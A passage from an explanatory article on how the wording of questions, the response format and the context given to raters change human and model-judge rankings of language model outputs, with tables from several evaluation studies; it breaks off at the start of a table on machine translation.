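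A summary's coverage may be as hard to judge alone as a distortion rating. Without a second summary or the article, a rater can't easily tell whether four main points are many or few, whereas a grammatical mistake is obvious. Hsee (1998) found that a better option can even lose when people see one at a time. People who saw only one dinner set valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one. This can't explain StableLM's reversal against GPT-4, because the proofreaders saw the summaries together under every question.

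Describing the options differently can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that rewording a problem could reverse people's choices about money and human lives. People avoided a gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and accepted it when they were described as deaths. A comparable test for model outputs would be to ask some raters which summary is better and others which is worse.

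Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of reporting one they already had. He agrees with the baseball umpire in a joke he quotes, who says pitches are nothing until an umpire calls them. A constructed preference can depend on the procedure used to elicit it without being random, as with the student who kept pricing the riskier bet higher.

### Three explanations for a reversal

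The ranking may reverse because raters correctly answered two different questions. If so, their choices should follow qualities that the evaluator can measure separately, and rewording a question without changing its meaning should make little difference. A rater who chose GPT-4 overall and StableLM for main details should see no mistake in either choice. Both rankings would be right, and the evaluator would have to decide which one suits the purpose of the evaluation.

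Another possibility is that the questions should have had the same answer, but the wording, the response format or the order of the options changed it. Raters should then give steady answers within each procedure and change them in a consistent direction between procedures. Many should also want to correct themselves when they see both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in when the interviewer showed how to keep winning points from them by trading the same two bets back and forth. Two refused to change, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The interviewers pressed hard, so some students may have changed their answers just to end the argument. Even if a reversal does come from the procedure, that doesn't show which ranking to trust, because choosing between two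 bets reveals a person's true preference no better than pricing them does.

Finally, raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "non-attitudes" for answers people give only because they were asked. They cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Raters without a settled preference change their answers about as often when the question stays the same as when it changes. Their changes go in both directions, so the win rate stays near 50% under every question, and any reversal can easily disappear in a new sample.

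Asking the same raters the same question twice, then a reworded version, then a different question would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Same question again | Same meaning, new wording or format | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to different questions | Few changes | Few changes | Many changes, towards the model that is better on the named quality |
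| Effect of the procedure | Few changes | Many changes, mostly in one direction | Changes that may come from the wording or format |
| No settled preference | Many changes, in both directions | Many changes, in both directions | About as many changes as on repetition |

Suppose raters change 10 choices out of 100 when they answer the same question again, 12 when the evaluator rewords it, and 50 when the evaluator asks about another quality. The raters are probably responding to the meaning of the new question. If rewording alone changes 40 choices, mostly in one direction, the procedure is causing the changes. If about 40 choices change in all three cases, in both directions, the raters probably have no preference.

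Raters may understand the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the question won't reveal these differences, because each rater could give the same answers every time. The evaluator would have to ask raters what they took the word to mean. Otherwise, hiring different raters could reverse a ranking without the evaluator knowing why, even though the wording stayed the same.

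For StableLM and GPT-4, a lack of settled preferences is the least likely explanation, because both win rates are far from 50%. The overall question and the main-details question mean different things, so most of the change probably comes from raters answering what they were asked, though the length of the summaries may also have influenced them. Shaib and colleagues don't report repeating or rewording either question, so we can't tell from their data whether another wording, such as "the most important facts", would have helped StableLM as much.

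## Asking a different question or changing the form of the answer

When raters compared AI answers with human ones from sites such as Reddit, they usually thought the human answer looked more human, but they preferred the AI's. That reversal is far too large to be noise. Other experiments kept the meaning of the question and changed only the response format, from scores to choices. This greatly changed how often raters declared a tie, but no experiment clearly shows that it reversed which model human raters preferred.

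### Which answer looks human and which one people prefer

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, where users vote on each other's answers. Language models wrote some of the answers from an instruction alone. For others, the model also saw a real answer to the same question as an example. For the rest, an extra step rewrote passages that explained their reasoning at needless length. The researchers paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same question, making 400 pairs.

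One hundred university students judged every pair. They saw the two answers side by side in random order, without votes, dates or authors' names, and answered two questions:

1. "Which answer looks more like it was written by a real platform user?"
2. "Which answer would you prefer to like or endorse?"

On each question, the answer that most students chose won the pair.

| How the AI answer was produced | Pairs | AI answer looks more human | AI answer preferred | Winner differs between questions |
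|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| With a real answer as an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Over-explained passages rewritten | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The last column, which the paper calls the reversal rate, is the share of answer pairs whose winner changed. A high rate need not reverse a ranking, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but here nearly all the changes favoured the AI. With an instruction alone, the AI answer won 9 of 134 pairs on looking human and 81 on preference. The winner changed in 76 pairs, so 74 must have changed in the AI's favour and two in the human's. Across all 400 pairs, 183 changed towards the AI and 12 towards the human writer.

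The number of pairs that changed is known here, so a paired test is also possible, unlike with the news-summary data. The change is nearly 12 standard errors for answers written from an instruction alone and more than seven for each of the other two groups. The win rates are also on opposite sides of 50%, with 95% confidence intervals that all end below 40% for looking human and all start at 52% or higher for preference. The evidence is weaker for preference, where the lowest win rate, 60.4%, is 2.4 standard errors above 50%.

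The students agreed unusually often about which answer they preferred. Cohen's kappa averaged between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the group of pairs. Even at the lowest value, two students chose the same answer about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the InstructGPT labelers. The students evidently had settled preferences, so random answers can't explain the reversal.

The students' responses to the two questions are consistent. Saying who wrote an answer is a guess about a fact, and a reader can recognise an AI's writing and still find it more useful. The result matters to an evaluator who treats sounding human as a sign of quality, because that evaluator would rank the human writers first and the raters would not. It is less useful for choosing between AI systems, because the three kinds of AI answer come in the same order on both questions and their preference rates are too close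 together to separate. The human answers in the researchers' collection also range from the least to the most popular under each question, so the AI answers did not necessarily beat the best human ones.

Both questions appeared on the same page, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one may have influenced the other. As with the news summaries, this could have made the reversal smaller or larger. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, avoided part of this problem. Raters submitted an overall preference between two recordings, and the software locked it before showing them six questions about specific criteria. The criteria could not affect the overall preference, but raters might still have favoured the recording they had chosen when they answered the later questions.

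### Small changes of wording

Evaluators often have to decide whether to ask which output raters "prefer" or which is better in some more specific sense. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such wordings with a simple game instead of text. Participants learned to drive a delivery van across a grid. Each move subtracts a little from the score, coins add points, reaching the destination earns a large reward, and hitting a sheep ends the run with a large penalty. Participants then compared pairs of short paths that began in the same place.

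Two sensible measures of a short path are its partial return, which is the points collected so far, and its regret, which is how far the van's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. These measures can rank paths differently. A path that picks up a coin while leading away from the destination may have a higher partial return than a path towards the destination, but it also has higher regret.

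The researchers asked each of three groups of nine people a different question. Because the researchers knew the value of everything on the grid, they could calculate how often people's choices matched each rule.

| Question | Rule the wording was meant to encourage | Match with that rule when asked "Which path do you prefer?" | Match with the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
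| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Only the wording about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.016). The wording about decisions may have had little effect because people already judged paths that way when asked only which they preferred.

Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test treats every choice as a separate observation when each person made nearly 50. If two of the nine people had followed the points on every choice and the other seven had behaved like the comparison group, the rate would have been 64.8%, almost exactly the observed rate. A different group of nine could easily have shown a much smaller effect, or a larger one.

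A follow-up experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. One group of ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers wanted this wording to make people consider both the points gained and where the van ended up. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it brought people's choices significantly closer to the rule about decision quality. The question that mentioned decision-making had no significant effect in this experiment either. Perhaps "start with" made people think of the path as the first step of a plan. People who write questions can't assume that raters will respond as intended. In the original experiment, the researchers had chosen their wordings by voting among themselves on which would work best.

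Wording also had a weak effect compared with training. In a separate experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate the points so far and choose by that number. Their choices matched the rule 75.5% of the time, versus 53.7% for an untrained group.

These results apply only partly to evaluations of text. The rules disagree because the van will keep driving after the part of the path that raters see. A single answer from a language model usually has no later steps, and the researchers note that the differences between their rules then largely disappear. The experiment may be a better guide to evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because a rater might judge either the progress made so far or the soundness of the plan. Participants had also learned how many points everything was worth. Raters of text have no such list, so they have more room to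 interpret a word like "better", and changing that word could have a larger effect than it did on the grid. The experiment can't show whether it would, and it also couldn't show a reversal in the ranking of models because it compared paths instead.

### Scores and choices for the same answers

Changing the response format isolates the effect of procedure better than changing the question, because raters can receive the same instructions about quality and differ only in how they answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two formats on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now obsolete model. Thirteen crowd workers saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both answers to an instruction and chose the better one or "equal". The guidelines told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well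 as their own judgement. The researchers pooled three workers' judgements for each item and converted the scores into choices, treating the higher-scored answer as the winner and equal scores as a tie.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Answer 1 scored higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Answer 2 scored higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

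The two formats produced the same verdict for 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on about 60%, which is the paper's headline result. In most of these disagreements, which make up 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%).

That smaller number is still substantial. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those, compared with the half expected if each had been chosen by coin toss.

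Scoring produced ties in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for choices. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so many pairs had to share a score, and workers who saw one answer at a time could not adjust their scores to separate two answers. The choice screen labelled the tie option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which discouraged ties and may explain some of the disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues report a figure that helps to estimate how much the verdicts would have differed if both groups had used the same format. They compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of the other three, giving full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. By the same scoring, agreement between the two formats is 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. Scores therefore matched choices about as well as one worker's choices matched the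 majority choice of three others.

The comparison isn't exact, because each side of the 63.1% figure pools three people's ratings, which removes some noise. Two panels of three using the same format would therefore probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, and the difference between their agreement rate and 63.1% would be the effect of the format. But much of the 60% disagreement would probably remain even if the format hadn't changed.

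Two further results fit this reading. When the two formats produced opposite winners, the answers' scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the formats produced the same winner. Noise can more easily change the verdict when the scores are close. The researchers also collected 1-to-7 scores from workers who saw both answers together. In 58% of cases, the verdict differed from the one based on scores for answers seen alone, although the scale was the same. Either seeing the answers together matters as much as switching from scores to choices, or most of the disagreement in both comparisons is noise.

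The workers' written explanations show that the format can change how people judge. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter answer "kind of boring". The workers who scored the answers separately gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5. They listed the rules the longer answer broke.

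The example resembles the psychologists' finding that people value options differently when they see each one alone, but it doesn't establish a general pattern. The paper's abstract describes nearly the opposite tendency, in which raters reward dense answers when scoring and accuracy when choosing. Length doesn't explain the workers' choices, since the answers they preferred and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words.

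### Does the format change which system wins?

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format could change a model evaluation's result. They collected scores and choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and trained a separate reward model on each. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human workers compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both formats. The table shows how much each reward model improved on Alpaca's ordinary win rate.

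| How people judged the answers | Gain from the reward model trained on scores | Gain from the reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Scores | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each system did better when people judged it in the format used for its training, and the order of the two systems changed with the format. The paper treats this as evidence that the format influences evaluation results, but the differences are small for a sample of 553 instructions. When people made choices, the system trained on choices won 45.1% of comparisons with DaVinci-003, and the system trained on scores won 39.2%. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 3 points if the results are independent. The 5.9-point lead under choices is about two standard errors, which is just enough for statistical significance, while the 0.7-point lead under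 scores is only about a quarter of a standard error.

People who made choices probably favoured the system trained on choices, while people who gave scores showed no detectable preference. The system trained on choices went from 5.9 points ahead when people made choices to 0.7 behind when they gave scores, a change of 6.6 points, or 1.6 standard errors. A paired analysis might give a clearer result, because both systems answered the same instructions and were compared with the same model, DaVinci-003. But a lead of 0.7 points would still not be good evidence that people preferred the system trained on scores. The workers also never compared the two systems directly with each other.

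The researchers repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge in place of human raters. With a different type of reward model, the system trained on choices led by 3.4 points under choices and trailed by 5.7 under scores. The change of 9.1 points is just over two standard errors, so the format probably affected this judge. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training feedback, and a system trained on its scores should be good at earning high scores from it. In another version, where the researchers trained Alpaca itself on the selected answers, the leads were only 1.3 and 1.0 points. The direction was the same each time, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the tests shared 553 instructions and much of their feedback, so they aren't independent confirmations.

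### The same people using both formats

Because different workers gave the scores and made the choices, some of the disagreement between formats could come from differences between the workers. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided this by having the same experts use both formats. Five specialists in each of three kinds of Chinese painting scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of these paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

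All five experts gave the same verdict in 42.4% of comparisons, but in only 28.7% when the researchers converted their scores into verdicts on the same pairs. Some experts gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 far more often than others did, and a comparison doesn't require them to use a scale the same way. But every expert scored the paintings before comparing them, and knowing the paintings better by then may account for part of the improvement. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts are more accurate, since experts can share a bias.

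The researchers slipped in repeated pairs to measure consistency. Depending on the expert, 7% to 22% of answers changed the second time, even though the question and format were the same. A study of format effects has to find more changes than that to show that the format made a difference.

Zhao and colleagues also used the experts' judgements to evaluate four versions of an AI model that scores paintings. They measured how closely each version's ranking of the paintings matched the experts', with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

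| Version of the model | Match with experts' scores and comparisons combined | Match with experts' scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the researchers' method | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| Trained on majority votes | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Trained on its own raw scores | 0.557 | 0.482 |
| Original | 0.504 | 0.461 |

Changing the experts' data shifted every result down but left their order the same. This is a weak test because the combined data already include some of the scores. A test against comparisons alone would have separated the formats more sharply.

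### What model judges add

Model judges can repeat an evaluation thousands of times, which makes the effects of format easier to measure, though they may not respond to format as people do. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five model judges on 403 pairs of responses in which only one response used information about the user appropriately. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. When the judges chose between the two, they were right 89.0% of the time. As with the human workers, the format mainly changed the number of ties. Choosing turned most of the ties into correct verdicts, but it also raised the share of wrong verdicts from about 1% to 11%.

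Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined how the format affects a ranking of many systems. Some judges consistently favour particular systems, and more test questions can't remove that bias. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to real differences between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. A value of 1 would mean that every judge produced the same ranking. For separate scores on MT-Bench, a well-known set of test questions for chatbots, the limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with only the six most recent ones. For choices between two answers it was 0.986. An evaluator who uses scores could therefore get a different ranking just by switching to another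 judge, which is much less likely with choices.

Choosing between two answers introduced a different bias, toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than when it appeared second. A system that wins 48% of comparisons overall would win about 52% if the evaluator always put it first, so order alone could reverse a close result. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the advantage. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and counted a tie whenever its choice changed with the order, which helps to explain why 47% of its choices were ties, compared with 31% for people.

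### Which changes reversed a preference

Only one change in the human experiments produced a reversal that clearly exceeds noise.

| What changed | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From "looks human" to "prefer" | AI answers and human answers | Reversal: the AI's win rate rose from 7% to 60% with an instruction alone, and also crossed 50% in the other two groups |
| From "prefer" to "better immediate outcomes" | Paths on a grid | Shift of about 10 points towards counting points so far |
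| From "prefer" to "better decision-making" | Paths on a grid | No detectable change |
| From choices to scores | Two systems built on Alpaca | A lead of 5.9 points disappeared, but no clear reversal |
| From scores and comparisons to scores alone | Four models that score paintings | Shift, with the order unchanged |

The reversal came from two questions with plainly different meanings, as did the one between StableLM and GPT-4 in the news-summary experiment.

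Changing the answer format had smaller effects, shifting win rates by a few percentage points, which can reverse a preference only when two systems are nearly tied. Leading models are often that close, so the lack of a clear reversal here shouldn't reassure evaluators comparing them. If the 6.6-point change in the Alpaca experiment is real, switching from choices to scores could move a system from 53% to below 50%. Confirming a reversal that small would take thousands of judgements in each format, far more than people gave on any single pair of systems in these experiments.

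## Giving raters more information about the user or the source

Raters often judge a chatbot's answer without knowing who asked the question, or a summary without having read the article. In the most direct test of telling them more, information about the user did not change which chatbot people preferred in any of three pairs, although it changed the verdicts of language models used as judges. Experiments on summaries and translations found larger changes in human rankings, but most of these experiments also changed the question or the raters.

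### Why the user matters

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that many preference questions are ambiguous without context. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Few judgements about chatbot answers are basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

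Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference between two responses. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favours an essay with facts about nutrition and history, and another favours an essay about the effect on the food industry. Because every pair was designed to reverse, these examples can't show how often context reverses preferences between ordinary outputs.

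Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured this with real models in *Contextualized Evaluations*. Their opening example is the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness may suit a healthy person but not someone with certain health conditions. Suppose answer A describes these benefits in detail, while answer B is less thorough but warns people with high blood pressure to limit caffeine. A rater who sees only the question could reasonably choose A. A rater who also sees that the user answered "Yes" to the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" would know that B is better for this user.

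Such questions are common in the collections that evaluators use. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five such collections, including Chatbot Arena. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, and some queries received more than one label. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. The models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, with several possible answers, and GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user. When people checked a sample, the majority judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

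### Who received the context

The experiment had three settings. In the standard one, neither the models nor the raters received any context. In the second, the models answered the query without context, but raters saw the context, a set of follow-up questions and answers, before choosing. In the third, the models also received the context and wrote new responses.

The results test for a reversal only when raters receive the context and the models don't, because the responses are then the same as in the standard setting. When the models receive the context too, the preferred model may just be better at using it.

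In each setting, people compared responses to 100 queries for each of three pairs of models. Three people judged every example, for a total of 2,700 ratings. They could choose either response or a tie, and the majority decided the result. The table gives the share of examples each model won, in the order the models are named, and the rest are ties.

| Human raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
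|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

When only the raters received context, the preferred model stayed the same in each of the three pairs. Win rates hardly moved in two pairs, while in the third, Claude's lead over Llama shrank, mainly because ties rose from 4% to 18%. The preferred model changed in two pairs, from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Jamba to Gemma, but only when the models also received the context and wrote new responses. Malaviya and colleagues cite the change to GPT-4o as an example of context reversing a ranking. That change matters to anyone choosing a model, but it is not a reversal in human judgement of the same outputs.

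Even those two changes are uncertain. The researchers dropped examples on which the three raters gave three different answers, which left between 80 and 93 per cell. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 45% to 62% and Gemma's from 42% to 59%. Each increase is about two standard errors, which suggests that the context had some effect. But Gemma's two win rates are each about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and GPT-4o's 45% is within one standard error of it, so the data don't firmly establish which model people preferred before and after the context was added.

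The sample is also too small for the fixed-response result to rule out a moderate shift. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's win rate was 45% whether or not raters saw the context, and Gemma's was 42% both times, but the margin of error on each change is about 16 points. The raters' choices may also have changed on many individual queries without affecting the totals. Each query's context described a different user, and a change towards GPT-4o for one user could cancel a change towards Gemini for another.

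Context might also make little difference to fixed responses for a simpler reason. Models that weren't told about the hypertension may both leave out blood pressure, which gives the rater no new reason to prefer either response. Each query had more than nine follow-up questions on average, so a typical context contained much more than one decisive fact, and two generic answers could easily fit a similar number of these details.

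### Agreement and the reasons raters gave

Raters agreed slightly more often about the same responses when they saw the context. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judgements that matched the majority answer for each example.

| Human raters | No context | Context for raters only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 66.0% | 71.3% |
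| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 71.3% | 74.0% |

None of these three increases was statistically significant. The only significant increase in agreement among people was for the Claude and Llama pair when the models also received the context, and it brought agreement to 74.7%. These percentages make agreement look higher than it is, because three people choosing at random among the three options would score 63%. The agreement rates and the number of dropped examples imply that all three people gave the same answer for 77 of 300 examples without context and 93 with it, while three-way splits fell from 53 to 32. Raters still split two to one on more than half of the examples.

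Agreement was higher, between 79% and 82%, for fixed responses that satisfied different numbers of the user's requirements. The paper compares this with 64% to 73% without context, but those figures are for model judges, and the human figures are 66% to 71%. The higher rates also exclude ties, which could explain part of the increase. Still, it makes sense that people agree more when one response visibly meets more of the user's needs.

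Context also changed the reasons raters gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into those about surface qualities, such as style, length and clarity, and those about content, such as relevance and correctness. The share about surface qualities fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when raters had context. The procedure caused part of this drop. Before giving an overall preference, raters with context had to check whether each response satisfied each of the user's answers, so they had just spent several minutes looking at content. The researchers also counted following the context as a content reason. We can't tell whether raters' reasons would have changed as much if they had only read the context.

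### Model judges reacted more strongly

The researchers gave the same task to panels of five model judges, which excluded the two models being compared. The panels judged all 1,881 queries.

| Model judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | 39% / 53% | 54% / 46% | 68% / 32% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | 47% / 47% | 45% / 55% | 75% / 24% |
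| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | 55% / 39% | 47% / 53% | 64% / 36% |

The leading model changed in all three pairs even though the responses stayed the same. The judges switched from preferring Gemini to preferring GPT-4o, and from Gemma to Jamba. Both changes are too large to be due to chance with this many queries. The third change is less impressive because Claude originally led Llama by only 0.3 points. The judges went from essentially no preference to preferring Llama.

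Unlike the people, the model judges received a different question when they were given the context. They were told to judge which response was better when they had no context, but to choose the response that "more accurately and completely incorporates the information from the query and context" when they did. The new instruction also told them to check each of the user's answers and favour the response that satisfied more of them. The new criterion, the added information, or both could therefore have caused the reversals. Ties fell from 6–8% to below 1%, as one would expect if the judges were counting requirements and picking the response that met more. Agreement between the judges rose by 8 to 11 points, about twice the increase for people.

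Leaving out ties, GPT-4o's win rate among the model judges rose by about 11 points with context, and Gemma's fell by about 12. The human data show almost no change in either pair, but their margin of error is 16 points, so they can't rule out changes of that size. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that context reverses the preferences of model judges but not of people.

Judging for a single type of user can change the results much more than judging for a random mix of users. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had model judges compare solutions to programming problems from the point of view of four invented users. The original prompts did not describe the user, so the models writing the solutions could not adapt them to that user. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rates on those prompts.

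| User described to the judges | Against GPT-OSS-20B | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 9% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 16% |
| Researcher | 8% | 63% |
| Advanced | 91% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 lost almost every comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company, when the judges imagined the user as a beginner, and won almost every one when they imagined an advanced programmer. The description of the user also determined which qualities the judges compared.

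When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77% of its comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B. An evaluator who told only the judges about the beginner would have recommended GPT-OSS-20B, while one who also told the models would have recommended GPT-5.1. The first result could be useful for a product that has no information about its users, and the second for a product that does.

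Information about the user can also change scores without changing the order of the models. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a model judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 when the judge had no user profile, but the same advice scored about 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and little support. Scores fell for all three models, so the result raises concerns about their safety but gives no reason to prefer one of them.

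*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) later applied the same scale to real ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge scored 5,657 health conversations twice, once without and once with what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Adding this history raised the share of fitness conversations rated high-risk from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. Fitness advice had been rated safer than answers about symptoms, but with the history it was rated about as risky or riskier in every country. Exercise that is harmless for most people can injure someone recovering from surgery, and a judge can't account for the surgery without information about it. The history changed the order of topics, not of models, and neither study checked the judge's profile-based scores against ratings from human experts.

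### Showing raters the article or another summary

For summaries, the missing information is usually the source text. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of judging the same summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Some of these methods used a reference summary, the human-written summary supplied with each article in the dataset.

| Method | What raters saw with the summary | What they judged |
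|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | Nothing else | How good it seemed as a summary of a longer article |
| Reference-free | The article | How well it captured the article's key points |
| Reference-based | The reference summary | How similar its content was to the reference |
| Atomic content units | The reference and a list of its facts | Whether each fact appeared in it |

Raters gave scores from 1 to 5 under every method except the last. For the last method, the researchers had split each reference summary into short facts, which they call atomic content units, and raters marked each fact as present or absent.

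One article was about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. Raters who had read the article scored GPT-3's summary higher than that of BRIO, a specialised summarisation model, at 4.00 to 3.33. Raters who compared the summaries with the reference scored BRIO's higher, at 3.66 to 3.33. BRIO's summary contained seven of the nine reference facts, while GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3 left out that Oscar was Brazilian and went off at half-time, but added that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty. The pundits' opinion is in neither the reference nor the list of facts, so GPT-3 got no credit for including it.

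The average scores show the same pattern.

| Summaries by | Prior preference | Reference-free | Reference-based | Reference facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first when raters saw the summary alone or with the article, and last when they used the reference. The summaries were the same each time, so this is a reversal. The paper gives no standard errors for these averages. If the gap between two summaries' scores varied by about one point from article to article, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.1. BRIO scored 0.27 below GPT-3 with the article and 0.33 above it with the reference, so each gap would be about three standard errors.

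The change in criterion probably explains the reversal better than the added information does. Raters who saw the reference had to judge how similar a summary was to it, which differs from judging how well the summary covered the article. Similarity to the reference may not be desirable here, since raters who scored the references liked them least. Reference-based methods penalise a model for including important facts that the reference omits, so a model that writes better summaries than the reference can lose.

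Liu and colleagues found similar results when they compared 12 specialised summarisation models, including BART and BRIO but not GPT-3. They calculated how closely the models' average scores under one method matched their average scores under another.

| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Prior preference and reference-free | 0.93 |
| Reference-based and atomic content units | 0.76 |
| Prior preference and reference-based | −0.06 |
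| Reference-free and reference-based | −0.25 |

With only 12 models, a correlation of −0.25 could easily be chance. The two methods therefore produced unrelated rankings, not opposite ones.

The correlation of 0.93 is more surprising, because it means that raters who read the article ranked the models almost the same way as raters who saw only the summaries. Perhaps they had general preferences about summaries and applied them regardless of the article. One of these seems to be a preference for longer summaries, since the correlation between a model's average summary length and its score was 0.83 without the article and 0.88 with it. But length was not all that mattered, because raters preferred GPT-3's summaries to BART's even though both averaged 69.5 words.

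Liu and colleagues looked for further evidence in the scores of four raters who had each judged about 20 articles. A rater's scores with the article had an average correlation of 0.40 with the same rater's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other raters' scores for the same summaries with the article. Raters' personal tastes therefore predicted their judgements better than other people's reading of the same article did. However, four raters are a small sample, and some may have remembered their earlier scores. Raters may also have repeated a high score because the article confirmed it, since a longer summary often does cover more of the article.

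If the pattern holds more widely, the proofreaders who ranked summaries by StableLM and GPT-4 before opening the article might have given much the same overall ranking had they read it first. Reading it first could still have changed their answers to the question about main details, which Liu and colleagues never asked raters without showing them the article.

### Single sentences and whole documents

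Machine translation researchers had met the same problem earlier. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that raters who scored one sentence at a time found no significant difference between their system's Chinese-to-English news translations and a professional's. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the same translations, both as isolated sentences and as whole articles. Four translators saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning, while others saw only the translations and chose the better English.

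| Question and text | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
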